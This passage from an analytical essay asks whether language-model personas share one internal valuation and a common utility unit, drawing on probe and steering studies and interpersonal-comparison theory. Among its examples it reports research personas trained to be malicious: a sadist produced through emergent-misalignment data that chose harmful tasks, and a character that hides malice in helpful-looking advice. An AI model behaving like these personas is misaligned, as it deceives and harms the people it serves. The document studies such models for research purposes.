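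Real activations aren't exactly equal, but many of them rise and fall together, and Gemma has 5,376 of them at each step. Very different sets of weights can therefore extract the same information. Gilg and colleagues make this point and rely more on how well the probes predict. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* gives a similar reason for caution. In three families of models, making the vectors for personality traits exactly perpendicular to each other made almost no difference to the models' behaviour.

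The low cosines are still informative. When Gilg and colleagues retrained the Assistant's probe with one of the five task collections left out, its cosine with the original never fell below 0.7, so changing the persona altered the weights much more than changing the tasks did. But the cosines can't show whether the network represents value differently for each persona, or whether a persona's description changes the activations so much that a probe needs new weights to extract the same information.

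A cosine of 0.09 is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The personas' probes therefore have a little in common even by this strict measure.

Preferences don't depend on a single direction, even in one persona, which is a more serious problem for the idea of one mechanism. Gilg and colleagues removed the Assistant's preference vector from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. On a wider range of characters, the second direction predicted utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. A third direction reached about 0.50 for characters with positive enthusiasms but only 0.16 for those whose descriptions reversed the model's usual preferences. When the researchers blocked the main direction while the network was making choices, 98 to 99 per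 cent of the choices stayed the same, so the network must also be using other information. Two personas could therefore share the preference vector and still differ in much of what determines their choices.

### Do personas made by training share it too?

So far, all the personas have come from prompts. Personas created by further training are a harder test of whether personas share an internal valuation, because that training changes the model's weights.

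Gilg and colleagues tested eleven characters that another group had trained into Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They included a sarcastic character, a poetic one and one that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. A probe trained on the original model beat the baseline for all eleven. The malicious character's utilities correlated with the original model's at −0.14, and the probe reached 0.25 for that character. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the best of five depths for each character.

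The probe in the main experiment might detect how well a task fits the persona's description in the prompt, rather than how much the persona wants to do it. The Llama characters also help address this objection, because they were trained and had no description in the prompt for the probe to rely on.

Gilg and colleagues got a very different result with a sadist persona that they trained into Qwen-3.5-122B. Half of the 1,485 training examples showed the sadist in character. The other half were harmful medical and financial answers of a kind that can make a model malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After training, the sadist chose the harmful task in 78 per cent of the pairs that tested whether it would. A probe trained on the sadist predicted the sadist's utilities at 0.71, and the Assistant's probe predicted the Assistant's at 0.94. When the researchers swapped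 the probes, the Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05.

Almost nothing transferred. The sadist's favourite topics were roughly the reverse of the Assistant's, so a probe that still tracked the Assistant's preferences would probably have correlated strongly and negatively with the sadist's. The correlation was near zero, which suggests that the Assistant's preference vector had lost most of its connection with either persona's preferences.

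This is one persona on one model, and it differs from the other cases in several ways at once. One possible cause is model size. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may represent preferences in a shared form because it has less capacity, while a larger one keeps the personas' representations more separate. They note that the preference vector also failed to steer choices on Qwen, although that model's unusual design might explain this. Mazeika and colleagues' simulated citizen assembly used a model with 70 billion parameters, between Gemma's 27 billion and Qwen's 122 billion. If size is the cause, it would be risky to assume that the citizens share as much as the personas on Gemma do.

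Another possible cause is the type of training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared several ways of making a model play historical figures such as Charles Darwin. It used probes to test whether the network came to represent the figure's outdated beliefs as true, for example that a substance called the aether carries light. A typical false statement scored 0 and a typical true one scored 1.

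On Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary training on 300 answers in character raised the score of the outdated beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, raised it by 0.12. Inducing emergent misalignment in the same model raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. It also turned the direction that represents truth, and the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58. Ordinary training in character left that direction nearly unchanged.

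Gilg and colleagues' results seem to fit this pattern. Their probe transferred to the Llama characters, which came from Open Character Training, but not to the sadist, which came partly from the data that causes emergent misalignment. If that kind of training rotates the direction for truth, it may well rotate the direction for preference too, and an old probe would then give wrong answers even if the network still valued options by a single mechanism. The comparison is tentative, because Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes might be detecting how plausible or coherent a statement is instead of whether the network treats it as true.

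Research on personality changes from further training also suggests that new characters can reuse representations the network already has. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a way to find directions in a network's activations that control traits such as "evil", demonstrated on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* quotes the researchers' finding that personality changes from further training strongly correlate with movement along these directions. But these models were small and the sadist was on a large one, so the finding doesn't settle whether size or training explains the sadist.

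A designer who wants comparable personas can avoid the problem of changed weights by making them all with prompts, though the question of size would remain.

### Emotion, truth and character traits

Preferences between tasks are only one sort of valuation, and researchers have looked for shared representations of several others.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as that abortion should be legal. They found the direction along which the model's activations varied most, and a statement's position on it correlated at 0.89 with the model's support. The same direction separated pleasant words from unpleasant ones, and true claims about the order of the alphabet from false ones. They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, and named it the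 valence-assent axis because it combines what is good with what is true.

This supports part of the premise. The shared-model argument requires one mechanism to cover different kinds of option, since a citizen might have to weigh a park against a tax cut, and also different personas. But Lu and colleagues' main experiments didn't vary the persona, so they can't show that Sanders and Trump would use the same axis. The axis also combines goodness and truth, so a high reading may mean that a persona wants the outcome very much, or just that it is confident it agrees with the statement.

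Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did vary the role in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, then had the model process conversations in which it seemed to play a part. In one, it enthuses about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, and its internal representation of the answers also reversed, so that false answers fell on the probe's "factual" side. Its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. In another conversation, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the representation switched back and forth with the speaker.

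One interpretation is that the network has a single axis for truth and places each claim on it according to the role. A shared valuation mechanism would treat preferences the same way, so a harmful task would score low for the Assistant and high for the evil persona on the same axis. Another interpretation is that the axis stopped representing truth in these conversations, in which case readings from different roles wouldn't mean the same thing. Lampinen and colleagues caution against assuming that a direction keeps its meaning, partly because steering along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

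Gilg and colleagues' work gives some support to the first interpretation for preferences, because they had an independent measure of what each persona wanted. When the persona changed, the probe's scores changed to better match the new persona's choices. The match was far from perfect, so the second interpretation may be partly right too.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that larger models adapted more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one showed little change. This is another reason not to generalise from one model size to another, although adapting isn't the same as keeping personas separate. The model's representations also changed much less when it had only written a science-fiction story and hadn't acted as a character in it. This may help to explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found that a prompt describing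 Darwin had little effect on what the network represented as true.

A network can apparently represent the truth while it plays a character who denies it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight probes for truth, deception and lying on personas who assert falsehoods. Many of them failed, but a new probe still separated true statements from false ones. By analogy, a network might represent what the active persona wants and also have its own valuation that stays the same for every persona. That valuation could provide a common unit, but Gilg and colleagues found no such valuation when they looked for the Assistant's preferences beneath the other personas.

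For emotions, the evidence leans toward shared representations. According to Gilg and colleagues' summary of *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging the network's activations over stories that featured each emotion. The stories involved all sorts of characters, and the resulting directions affect what the model writes in general, as one would expect if the characters share them. But averaging over many stories picks out what the characters have in common and hides how they differ, so the method couldn't have revealed separate machinery for each character.

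*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) comes closer to testing whether it matters whose experience a feeling belongs to. The researchers altered a model's activations to attach good or bad feeling to visits to particular zones. The model's later choices between zones followed the feeling, largely regardless of who had made the visit. The study leaves open whether the model has any representation of good and bad that applies only to itself.

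Even shared emotion directions may not be equally active in every persona. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence for good and bad feelings in language models, describes a comparison of one network before and after post-training. The average activity of the emotion directions had shifted, and according to the review, post-training seemed to dampen intense emotions in general. The Assistant might therefore use the same representations as other characters but activate them less strongly.

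The clearest evidence against a shared valuation concerns character traits. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 machine-learning workshop paper, reports that vectors for traits such as assertiveness differed when they were extracted separately for different prompted personas. The differences were consistent across traits. Steering with vectors from different personas also changed the model's behaviour differently, and probes varied in accuracy. The low cosines between preference probes could be explained by the fact that different weights can do the same job, but that explanation is less convincing here.

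Traits differ from valuations, though, because their meaning can depend on the persona. Assertiveness in a mathematician may mean insisting on a proof, while in a strategist it may mean dominating a negotiation, so it would be surprising if one vector captured both equally well. "How good is this for me?" is a simpler question that means the same thing for every persona, and a network might well answer it more uniformly.

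*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) examined where in a network the differences between personas arise. Three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, read statements typical of particular political views, ethical theories and personalities. The activations for different outlooks diverged strongly only in the last third of the network. However, the models were reading other people's statements, not playing the characters, so this result may not mean that personas share most of their processing and separate only near the end. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, where the model did play the characters, transfer between personas was about as good in the last third of Gemma as in the middle.

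### How much of the premise survives?

The claim that a network uses one mechanism to value options for every persona is too strong. In Gemma, a probe trained on one persona accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in another prompted persona's utilities, based on an average correlation of 0.44. A probe trained on the Assistant accounts for about 68 per cent of the variation in the Assistant's own utilities. A probe trained on four personas accounts for about 50 per cent of the variation for a persona it was not trained on.

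These figures probably understate how much the personas share. If a probe transfers, the network must represent some of what both personas value in a similar form. If it doesn't, the personas may use separate machinery, but the network could also do the same calculation for both and store the results differently, or the probe could have picked up a shortcut. The rise from 0.49 to 0.71 shows that single-persona probes missed something the personas had in common, and a better method might find more.

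Even a better method might not find that personas share all of their valuation, because some of the differences between them have real effects on behaviour, as the trait vectors show. The sadist persona on Qwen showed no sharing at all. The most defensible version of the premise is that prompted personas on a medium-sized model share a substantial part of their valuation. How much is shared in larger models, and by some trained-in personas, is unknown.

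The strong version of the shared-model argument requires more than partial sharing. If a persona computes part of its valuation separately, that part could have its own scale, and the personas' numbers couldn't simply be added. The weak version allows partial sharing, but it still requires the shared part to give the same reading for the same strength of preference in every persona. Correlations between scores and utilities can't show that it does.

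## Does one shared network imply one shared unit?

Suppose researchers had found that one mechanism computed the value of every option for every persona. The shared-model argument would still depend on the step from one mechanism to one unit. To test that step, we can write the network's valuation as a function F(*x*, *p*), where *x* is an outcome and *p* is the active persona. F(park, Sanders) is the value the network computes for the park while simulating Sanders. Because there is only one network, there is only one F, and all its outputs seem to be in the same unit.

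### Each persona can have its own scale

Choose any positive number *a*(*p*) and any number *b*(*p*) for each persona, and define a new function:

G(*x*, *p*) = *a*(*p*) F(*x*, *p*) + *b*(*p*)

The difference between two outcomes *x* and *y* is then

G(*x*, *p*) − G(*y*, *p*) = *a*(*p*) × [F(*x*, *p*) − F(*y*, *p*)]

The constant *b*(*p*) cancels out and *a*(*p*) is positive, so F and G rank the outcomes the same way for each persona. G also fits each persona's choices between gambles, and it fits how often the persona picks each outcome if the noise is also multiplied by *a*(*p*). The personas' choices therefore can't be used to tell F from G, although the two can differ on which option has the higher total utility for a group.

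G, like F, is a single function of outcome and persona. Anyone can write such a function for any group, including humans, by letting F(*x*, Adam) be the real Adam's utility and F(*x*, Eve) the real Eve's. Writing their utilities as one function doesn't make them comparable.

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) gives the exact condition for a common unit. When each person's utility *u* is rescaled to *au* + *b*, *a* must be the same for everyone, though *b* can vary from person to person. The personas' choices don't impose that condition, and neither does writing their utilities as one function.

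A defender of the shared-model argument could reply that a shared mechanism is more than shared notation. Suppose that the network values a place by multiplying its features by the persona's tastes and adding up the results:

F(*x*, *p*) = greenery of *x* × *p*'s taste for greenery + books in *x* × *p*'s taste for books

All the personas now share the same multiplication and addition. But if all Adam's tastes become ten times larger, his values do too, and he still makes the same choices. The scale therefore comes from the persona's tastes, which can change size while the shared operations stay the same.

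Programs on the same computer often share hardware without sharing a unit. One shopping program might store prices in yen and another in dollars. Both use the same processor, the same subtraction circuit and the same number format, and each can tell which of two shops sells cheaper bread. But if the first has stored a price of 450 and the second a price of 3, their sum, 453, isn't an amount in either currency. Inspecting the processor wouldn't help anyone convert one price into the other.

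Personas share the network's weights, which contain everything it has learned, as well as a processor. They could still lack a common utility scale, just as a shopping program can load a different price file for each customer, in yen for one in Tokyo and in dollars for one in Chicago. The program works for both customers without an exchange rate because it never compares prices from different files. It would need an exchange rate only if the two customers wanted to split a bill.

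A common unit is more likely if the network sometimes has to compare personas' preferences. When a text describes one character making a choice, the network can predict it using any scale for that character's preferences. But when Adam and Eve argue over soup in a story, the ending may depend on who cares more, and a network could predict it more easily if it represented both preferences in the same unit. This is probably the best reason to expect training to produce some common scale. It isn't conclusive, because the network could instead learn conventions about how such arguments end. Narens and Luce showed that people can agree completely about whose preference is stronger without there being a true common unit.

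### An activation is a physical quantity

The rescaling argument ignores what can be observed inside the network. An economist can multiply a person's utilities by ten without changing anything about the person, because the numbers only represent the person's choices. But an activation of 3 is a fact about the network, and changing it to 30 would change the calculation. A defender of the shared unit can therefore say that the network computes F and that G is an invention.

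This answer is right that a network can have a definite internal scale that its choices don't reveal. But the defender also needs equal activations to mean equally strong preferences in every persona.

List isolates this assumption for people. Suppose an observer can measure a signal that rises with the difference in a person's utility between two options, such as facial expression, heartbeat, neural activity or how spontaneously the person chooses. (A network that answers with a single letter does the same amount of arithmetic for every choice, so it has no counterpart to spontaneity, but its activations provide plenty of other signals.) The signal lets the observer compare people's utilities if the same rule converts strength of preference into signal for everyone. Without that assumption, one person's utilities could be ten times larger and their signal could rise a tenth as fast with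 each unit, and every measurement would stay the same.

Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, defends a similar assumption for humans, arguing that types of evaluative attitude correspond to types of brain state. The idea looks even more promising for personas, since they all run on the same weights, while no two brains have the same wiring.

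However, experiments on monkeys show that even the same neurons can use different scales at different times. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), Rustichini, Conen and colleagues recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices. Some of these neurons represent the value of one juice on offer. Their firing rate changes almost linearly with that value, but the slope depends on the range of amounts in the current session. When the range doubles, the slope halves, so the neurons can use their full range of firing rates in every session. Neuroscientists call this range adaptation.

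Suppose the experimenters offer up to two drops of juice A and up to five drops of juice B. One drop of A produces half the maximum firing rate in the neurons for A, and 2.5 drops of B do the same in the neurons for B. If the experimenters start offering up to ten drops of B, five drops produce that rate, so the same activity in the neurons for B now represents twice as much juice.

In 220 sessions, Rustichini and colleagues halved or doubled the range of one juice partway through and measured how many drops of juice B the monkey would accept in place of one drop of juice A. If the monkeys had compared firing rates directly, this exchange rate should have changed by a factor of about two. The average change was a factor of 1.006, which is indistinguishable from no change. Later stages of the decision must therefore correct for the adaptation, perhaps by changing the strength of the connections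 from these neurons. The researchers point out that without a correction, firing rates would be "intrinsically ambiguous".

An outside observer would find it hard to make the same correction. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the neurons adapt only partially to the highest and lowest values on offer. The observer therefore can't assume that the neurons always use their full range. *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* reports evidence that human brains adapt too, based on scans of people choosing between immediate and delayed payments. The brain's own correction may also be incomplete, since *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* links range adaptation to risky choices that change irrationally with the context.

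In 164 sessions, Rustichini and colleagues found that the monkeys also chose less consistently when the range was wider. Their choice curves were shallower, so the same difference between two offers produced log-odds closer to zero. If log-odds don't keep a constant unit even within one monkey, it would be rash to assume that they do across personas.

Unlike a brain, a language model can't adapt by strengthening or weakening its connections in ordinary use, because its weights stay fixed. This could help the defender. But the prompt, which includes the persona's description, does change the activations. Most modern language models also rescale their activations to a standard size at each stage of processing. If a vivid description adds a lot of other activity, the part that represents preference could shrink after rescaling, even if the persona cares just as much. Later stages might correct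 for this, as the monkey's brain does.

There is less reason to expect that correction between personas, though. A monkey that didn't correct for the range would get less of the juice it likes, but a network wouldn't be penalized for using a larger scale for Trump than for Sanders, as long as it predicted each one's choices correctly.

The appeal to physical quantities therefore doesn't support the strong version of the argument. It could support the weak version if experimenters found an activation that related to strength of preference in roughly the same way in every persona. Sharing a network makes such an activation easier to look for, but doesn't guarantee that it exists.

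### From one persona to its neighbours

A shared network best supports a common scale when two personas are nearly the same. If an experimenter runs the electrician from Ohio twice with the same prompt, the network does the same calculation both times until the program draws a letter at random, so the two runs can't have different scales. The strong version is therefore true for identical personas, but an assembly of them would have no disagreements to settle.

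Suppose the experimenter changes the electrician's age from 52 to 53. It would be odd if this doubled the strength of everything the electrician wanted. A long series of small edits could turn the electrician into any other citizen, and if each edit changed the scale only slightly, the experimenter could bound the total change.

In the forum post about vague comparisons between brains, such limits widen quickly. The first two changes to a brain have a net effect of between −2 and +3 units of unpleasantness, a range 5 units wide. Repeating both changes gives a range of −4 to +6, which is 10 units wide. A further change that adds between 2 and 3 units makes the range −2 to +9, which is 11 units wide. The range can also shrink, because reversing a change restores the original brain and makes the net effect exactly zero.

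A common unit depends on the ratio between two scales, so limits on how far the scales can differ multiply instead of adding. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, offers a formula for people who share a zero point. If *d* is the psychological distance between two people and *c* is a constant greater than 1, neither person's scale can be more than *c*^*d* times the other's. Suppose each edit to a persona counts as a distance of one and *c* is 1.1, so that an edit changes the scale by at most about 10 per cent. One scale could then be up to 2.6 times the other after ten edits and up to 117 times after fifty.

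In the easier version of the six-citizen example, B needs a conversion rate above 0.4, which is guaranteed if its supporters are at most nine edits away from the other citizens. In the harder version, B needs a rate above two thirds, which is guaranteed only up to four edits. The weak version could settle some disagreements between similar citizens this way, but not many between a typical Democrat and a typical Republican.

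The difficulty is finding *c*. An experimenter who knew how much each edit changed the scale could already compare the personas. Assuming that the scale changes smoothly isn't enough, because it could rise a hundredfold in many tiny steps without affecting any persona's choices. A small edit to the text can also make a large difference to the character. Changing "placid" to "passionate", for example, might strengthen every preference. Gilg and colleagues changed what a character wanted by rewriting one sentence of a ten-sentence biography.

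Chains of comparisons can also lead to a contradiction. Pivato imagines four types of people in a circle, each of whom can compare themselves only with the types on either side. Each type judges that the next type around the circle would be better off than they are, even with one unit less utility. So the second type with 8 units is better off than the first with 9, the third with 7 is better off than the second with 8, the fourth with 6 is better off than the third with 7, and the first with 5 is better off than the fourth with 6. The first type would then be better off with 5 units than with 9, which is impossible.

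The same thing could happen to the unit if an experimenter edited an electrician into a teacher, then a farmer, then a nurse, and then back into the original electrician. If the estimated scale rose 5 per cent at each of the four steps, the electrician's scale would be 1.22 times itself, which is a contradiction. Pivato proves that, under some technical conditions, no such contradiction arises if neighbouring comparisons agree where they overlap and any loop can shrink to a point through intermediate types.

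Experimenters who work with personas have an advantage because they can easily describe a character halfway between an electrician and a teacher, while nobody can produce a person halfway between the real Adam and the real Eve. Checking whether the conversions between personas cancel out around loops would expose bad estimates, but it couldn't prove that the remaining estimates were right. If every persona had its own scale *a*(*p*), the correct conversions would cancel out around every loop, and so would the conversions for any other choice of *a*(*p*).

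### Is an equal scale the simplest assumption?

Harsanyi argued in 1955 that when there is no evidence of a difference between two scales, the simplest assumption is that they are equal. In a passage that List quotes, he says that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, supposing a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". The philosopher I. Waldner similarly argued in 1972 against postulating differences without a reason. The philosopher Donald Davidson replied that there may be no scientific reason to postulate anything at all.

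List supports the appeal to simplicity by comparing it with how people interpret language. When another English speaker says "rabbit", you could interpret the word as "undetached rabbit part" and adjust the rest of the translation to fit. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no behaviour could rule this out. People still assume that "rabbit" means rabbit, and they understand each other well. List thinks that people could compare utilities on the same basis. The evidence wouldn't determine the comparison, but the choice of scale wouldn't be arbitrary.

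Rossi disagrees that equal scales make a theory simpler. The relative strength of Adam's preferences helps explain what he does, but comparing them with Eve's explains nothing further about either person. A theory that records both people's utilities without comparing them therefore explains just as much with one fewer assumption. Rossi accepts that assuming equal scales makes group decisions easier, but thinks the real justification is then the fairness of those decisions. The choice between Rossi's neutral theory and List's default depends on what the theory is for. A psychologist can leave the comparison out, but the designer of the assembly needs some conversion rate to add up intensities.

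The principle also applies to fewer personas than it seems to, because Harsanyi's version covers only people who are alike in every relevant observable respect. Personas share weights but differ in activations, and the probe and trait-vector experiments suggest that they also differ in how the network represents what they want. Someone applying the principle would have to decide which of these differences affect the scale before assuming that personas share one.

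A more practical problem is that several equally simple assumptions about the common scale conflict. Suppose one persona prefers the park to the library with log-odds of 2, and another with log-odds of 1. On a ten-point scale, the first rates the park 3 points higher than the library, and the second rates it 6 points higher. If log-odds have the same scale for both personas, the first persona's preference is twice as strong. If ratings do, the second's is twice as strong. One could also assume that equal activations mean equal utility. The shared network doesn't make any of these assumptions the natural choice, because the same weights produce the log-odds, the ratings and the activations.

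The appeal to simplicity supports the strong version only as a convention. The designer can declare that one unit of log-odds counts equally for every citizen, and defend this as a sensible default until evidence points to a different rate. That may be good enough for a low-stakes experiment, but adopting a rule for counting preferences doesn't measure how strong they are.

### A desire that everyone shares

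Someone with two price files in unknown currencies could estimate the exchange rate from an item that appears in both. If a loaf of bread costs 450 in one file and 3 in the other, they could reasonably guess that 150 units of the first currency are worth one unit of the second. This assumes bread has about the same real price in both places.

A desire that every persona shares could play the part of the bread. List describes the method in general terms. The designer chooses two situations, *x*₀ and *y*₀, and stipulates that moving from *x*₀ to *y*₀ is worth the same to everyone. For example, *x*₀ could be a day without food and *y*₀ a day with enough to eat. Each persona's utilities on the new scale are then

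U(*x*, *p*) = [F(*x*, *p*) − F(*x*₀, *p*)] / [F(*y*₀, *p*) − F(*x*₀, *p*)]

Replacing F with G multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same *a*(*p*), and *b*(*p*) cancels out of both. The fraction is therefore the same for F and G, so we can no longer rescale each persona separately. If the gap between the park and the library is a tenth of the gap between hunger and food for one persona, and a fifth for another, the second persona's preference is twice as strong. The experimenter can find these fractions by offering the personas gambles.

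The result depends on the stipulation, which List calls normative. Choices can show that Adam and Eve both prefer food to hunger, but not that they prefer it equally strongly. Some anchors, such as hunger, are more plausible than others, such as opera tickets.

A prompt can also create a persona who doesn't share the desire. Suppose the anchor is relief from pain, and one persona enjoys pain. In this persona's own units, relief minus pain is −2, and the park minus the library is +4. Dividing 4 by −2 gives −2, which puts the library above the park. The division reverses all the persona's preferences, which no legitimate change of scale can do. The designer could ignore the minus sign, but that would assume this persona wants pain exactly as much as others want relief from it, and there is no obvious reason to think so.

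A persona who barely has the desire used as the unit also causes trouble, and the error is harder to notice. Suppose the utility gap between hunger and food is 0.5 for an ascetic and 10 for an ordinary citizen, and both have a gap of 4 between the park and the library. Dividing by the food gap gives the citizen a preference of 0.4 and the ascetic a preference of 8. The ascetic then gets twenty times as much influence over the town's plans because of a weak interest in food.

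List allows different anchors for different people, so the designer could use a different anchor for the persona who enjoys pain. But deciding that a beating means as much to this persona as relief means to others requires the comparison that the anchor was supposed to supply. The designer could instead use each persona's own best and worst outcomes. This avoids reversals, since nobody prefers the worst to the best, but it gives a passionate persona and a placid one the same range. Sevilla objects to this rule for humans because it counts two people as equally well off whenever both have their favourite option, even if one is depressed and the other is happy.

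Using several anchors would be safer. The designer could compare two personas on food, sleep, warmth and relief from pain, and calculate a conversion rate from each. If the rates were 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and −3, the designer could reasonably discard the last as a reversed desire and conclude that the true rate is probably near 2. If they were 0.3, 0.9, 2 and 5, the designer couldn't settle even the easier version of the six-citizen example, whose threshold is 0.4. The anchors should also concern the persona's own comfort. Damien Kross enjoys other people's suffering, so an anchor such as ending a famine would be reversed for him, but he might dislike toothache as much as anyone.

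Agreement among anchors would support the weak version, at least for personas with ordinary human needs. But this support would depend little on the shared network, because an experimenter could also use food and sleep to compare a persona on Google's Gemma with one on Meta's Llama, or to compare two people.

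## Could a signal inside the network serve as the common unit?

Two people who have each marked a thermometer with their own scale can find the conversion by dipping both thermometers into ice water and then into boiling water. Utilities seem to have no equivalent of the water. In a 1957 book on game theory, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" that two people could both measure to find how their units are related.

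Unlike with people, an experimenter can intervene on the network while it simulates a persona and raise or lower the persona's valuation of an option by a known amount. If a change of a given size meant the same thing for every persona, it could serve as the common unit.

### What an outside thing has to do

Caradonna and Raines, who quote Luce and Raiffa's remark, turn it into a definition. They consider a family of changes φ_t, where *t* is the size of the change. For example, φ_t could add *t* dollars to whatever a person already has. It must be possible to define the changes without knowing anyone's preferences, and they must add up, so that a change of 2 followed by a change of 3 is the same as a change of 5. The family is a common unit for a group if

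u(φ_t(*x*)) = u(*x*) + *t*

for every member's utility function u, every outcome *x* and every feasible *t*. If the unit is a dollar and Adam finds the library plus $20 exactly as good as the park, his utilities for the two differ by 20. A difference of 20 in Eve's utilities then also means $20.

A change can serve as someone's unit only if they always want more of it and adding the same amount to two options never reverses their preference between them. Money fails the second condition for a resident who would choose the library when poor and the park when rich.

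Several units can meet these conditions, and the choice of unit can change which option is best for a group. Suppose Adam prefers the park by $20 and Eve prefers the library by $30, so the library is the better choice when measured in dollars. Both also like quiet, and an hour of it is always worth $10 to Adam and $40 to Eve. Adam's preference is then worth 2 hours of quiet and Eve's is worth 45 minutes, so the park is the better choice when measured in hours. Caradonna and Raines accept that economic or ethical considerations have to settle which unit to use. They show that a planner can consistently treat utilities in a common unit as sharing a scale, but they don't claim that these utilities reflect what anyone feels. This is a weaker claim than Jevons wanted.

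Some groups have no common unit. If every change that pleases one member displeases another, there is nothing they both want more of. Personas as opposed as the Assistant and Damien Kross come close to this, at least when the options concern how to treat other people.

Luce later suggested a way to compare people's utilities without an outside standard. *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people* (2010) adds to the theory of gambles the operation of receiving two things together. People then fall into three types, two of which have absolute utility scales that could in principle be compared. The unit in Luce's approach comes from a person's own preferences, whereas a push on the network's activations would come from outside them.

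### A dose of steering as the unit

Steering means adding a vector, scaled by a number called the dose, to a network's activations as it runs. If the experimenter adds the preference vector while the network reads about the park, the active persona should become more likely to choose the park. The proposal here is to use the dose as a common unit for personas, combining Caradonna and Raines's definition with existing steering experiments. It doesn't seem to have been published.

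Suppose the network represents the value of each option and then converts the difference into log-odds, the quantity that paired choices reveal:

log-odds of park over library = *g* × (value of park − value of library + dose)

Here *g* is the active persona's decisiveness, or how strongly a difference in value affects its answers. Choice rates alone can't separate *g* from the difference in value. Steering can, because a dose of one raises the log-odds by exactly *g*. Dividing the unsteered log-odds by this amount gives the preference in doses:

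| Persona | Log-odds for the park | Log-odds added by one dose | Preference in doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first persona chooses the park more consistently than the second only because it is more decisive. Half a dose in the library's favour would make either of them indifferent. The third chooses the park as often as the first, but it would take a full dose to make it indifferent. The sampling temperature also no longer matters, because it multiplies both columns of log-odds by the same factor.

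If one dose shifted every persona's log-odds equally, the designer of the citizen assembly could add log-odds without conversion, as in the strong version of the shared-model argument. If the shifts differed, they would provide the conversion rates that the weak version requires.

A dose also has an advantage over hunger or pain as a shared reference point because it could work even for personas who want opposite things. A persona can enjoy pain, which reverses the scale, but a positive dose should make any persona favour the option more.

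A dose doesn't fit the definition perfectly. Caradonna and Raines's changes alter what people get, while a dose alters only how the network processes an option, and the town's park stays the same. The preference vector also came from the Assistant's choices, so its definition depends on the Assistant's preferences. An experimenter could avoid the second problem by using a vector from another source.

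The simple formula has some support within limits. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. They put up to 128 answers in character into the prompt and steered the model towards the character at the same time. They modelled the log-odds of an answer in character as

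log-odds = *a* × dose + *b* + (a term that grows with the number of examples)

and the model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. The same *a* applied however many examples the prompt contained. This is encouraging, because the examples were gradually turning the default character into another one, and the effect of a dose didn't have to change for the formula to fit. But the vector pointed towards the character itself, so *a* measures how easily the model takes on a character rather than how much the character wants something. The formula also failed at large doses.

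### What steering does to different personas

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices between pairs of tasks by adding the Assistant's preference vector while the network processed one task and subtracting it while the network processed the other. At the largest strength they report, 6% of the typical activation size, the Assistant chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

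The same vector moved the other six personas from about 5% to about 95% on average. This difference, called the swing, ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points. The vector even made the evil persona choose benign tasks. So a positive dose seems to count as "more" for every persona tested, which is the first requirement for a common unit.

The similar swings don't show that a dose has the same size for every persona. Because the researchers steered each task in turn, the curves are symmetrical around 50%. A swing of 81 points therefore ends at 90.5%, a log-odds of about 2.3, and a swing of 96 points ends at 98%, a log-odds of about 3.9. Measured in log-odds, a dose has about 1.7 times as much effect on the most responsive persona as on the least responsive one.

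Even that figure is unreliable, because log-odds are hard to measure near the ends of the scale. If a persona chooses the favoured task 594 times out of 600, its log-odds are 4.6. Choosing it 597 times out of 600 would raise them to 5.3.

Pooling many pairs of tasks causes a larger distortion. Suppose a dose adds 3 to the log-odds that a persona chooses the task the dose pushes toward. The first persona is indifferent between the tasks in every pair, so the dose raises its choice rate from 50% to 95%. The second has a clear favourite in every pair, with log-odds of 3. It chooses the favourite 99.8% of the time when the dose pushes toward it, and chooses evenly when the dose pushes toward the other task. Averaged over both cases, it chooses the dosed task 75% of the time, a log-odds of only 1.1. The second persona looks much less responsive, although the dose shifted both personas' log-odds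 equally. A flat curve can therefore result from strong preferences instead of a small response to the dose, and the published averages can't separate the two.

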